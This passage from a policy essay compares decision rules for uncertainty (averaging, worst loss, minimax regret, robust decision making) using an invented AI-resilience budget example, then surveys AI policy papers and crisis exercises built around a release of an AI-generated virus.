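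Averaging losses also makes the result depend on how planners divide up the possible attacks. If they give the three attacks in the example equal weight, the average loss is 36.7 for the mixed plan and 40 for the broad plan. But they could reasonably split the unforeseen attack into two, such as an unknown virus and an unknown toxin. With four attacks of equal weight, the mixed plan's average loss rises to 41.25 and the broad plan has the lower average, even though the threats themselves haven't changed. Popper warns that people can game a decision in a similar way, by adding redundant data and model runs until they crowd out other views.

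Mogensen and Thorstad raise the same difficulty more generally. If a plan counts as robust because it succeeds in a large share of futures, then measuring that share looks a lot like assigning probabilities, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. They suggest that supporters of RDM may be able to answer this objection.

Some decision rules don't depend on how many futures planners list. Splitting one attack scenario into two doesn't change a plan's worst loss or largest regret, as long as each plan does equally well against both. Planners can also use robust decision making (RDM) to test plans against many sets of probabilities and report where the preferred plan changes. This still uses probabilities, but planners don't have to treat any one set as correct.

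No method can test a plan against a future that nobody has imagined. RDM reduces this problem because people add futures as they go and a computer searches for combinations they wouldn't have thought of. But the computer only varies the quantities in its model. If the model includes only attacks that harm people directly, no run will produce a failed harvest.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether to endorse the argument that a plan which does well in all the futures people can imagine is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in the others. For these defences, whether the argument holds seems to depend on why they succeed. A respirator's performance against many known viruses is good evidence of how it would perform against an unknown airborne one, because the filter works by the same physics each time, but it is no evidence about protection from an attack on crops.

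### Ignoring likelihood

Rules based on regret or the worst loss can also give too much weight to remote possibilities. In the example, planners who minimise the largest regret would choose the mixed plan even if they were 99% sure of the forecast, although its expected loss would then be 16.9, against 10.9 for the tailored plan. Planners who have good evidence about likelihood should use that evidence.

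Adding an option that nobody wants can also change which plan the rule selects. Suppose a fourth plan leaves a loss of 20 from an unforeseen attack but does nothing against the other two. Nobody would choose it, because its largest regret is 90. But it lowers the best possible loss from an unforeseen attack from 40 to 20, so the mixed plan's regret there rises from 15 to 35. The broad plan's largest regret is still 30, so the rule now selects the broad plan. Planners should therefore be suspicious if their choice changes when they add or remove an option that nobody wants.

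Cautious rules can also justify too much spending. Sarma and colleagues discuss the common argument that governments should prepare for AI to advance quickly, because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. They accept that the argument has some merit but point out that, taken far enough, it can justify almost any precaution. The forgone benefits are real but hard to see, since nobody can count the inventions that a badly designed rule prevented. The invented example fixes the budget, so its regrets can help decide how to divide the money but not how much to spend.

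It therefore makes sense to compare the results of these rules. If the mixed plan has the smallest regret and also the lowest expected loss for every value of $p$ that anyone seriously believes, planners have little reason to keep arguing about probabilities. If the rules lead to different plans, planners can at least see which belief or attitude to risk explains the difference.

### Few uses in AI policy so far

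Nobody seems to have published a full robust decision making (RDM) analysis of how to divide an AI resilience budget. Climate and water planners have used the method for years, but in AI policy it has mostly influenced how people write about uncertainty.

Mengesha makes the most direct case for testing plans against hundreds of futures. Planners who insist on a forecast first may get stuck because they can't agree on one, or may agree and become overconfident. Mengesha's method would avoid both problems, but the paper does not apply it to any particular plan.

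Sarma and colleagues sort policies into those worth having whenever advanced AI arrives and those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, while the second includes strict near-term safety rules. This is a qualitative form of robust planning, with no model to estimate how much worse each policy would do in the futures it doesn't suit.

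In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar argument about national strategy. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence, however it develops, and to keep as many options open as possible. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up their response and adjust it as conditions change. Both papers are compatible with adaptive pathways, but neither works out a budget or compares plans numerically.

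The nearest thing to systematic testing is a series of crisis exercises. For *Infinite Potential* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts had to respond to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Girven, who helped to run them, reports that the wider programme has held 52 exercises on nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play.

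The exercises cover only nine scenarios, compared with 1,611 futures in the climate study, which is too few to map where a plan fails. Unlike a simulation, though, they can show how officials behave when a warning is ambiguous. In the invented example, the value of a signpost depends heavily on $r$, which depends on both how early the sign appears and how long officials hesitate. Analysts could measure that hesitation in an exercise and then use the result in a model.

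Analysts could do a first RDM study of a resilience budget without a model of AI progress. They could let the probability of each attack take any value and compare a few ways of dividing the money between, say, respirators, sequencing and vaccine platforms. They would need rough ranges for how much damage each defence prevents at different funding levels and how long it takes to deploy, but for many of these defences nobody has measured either.
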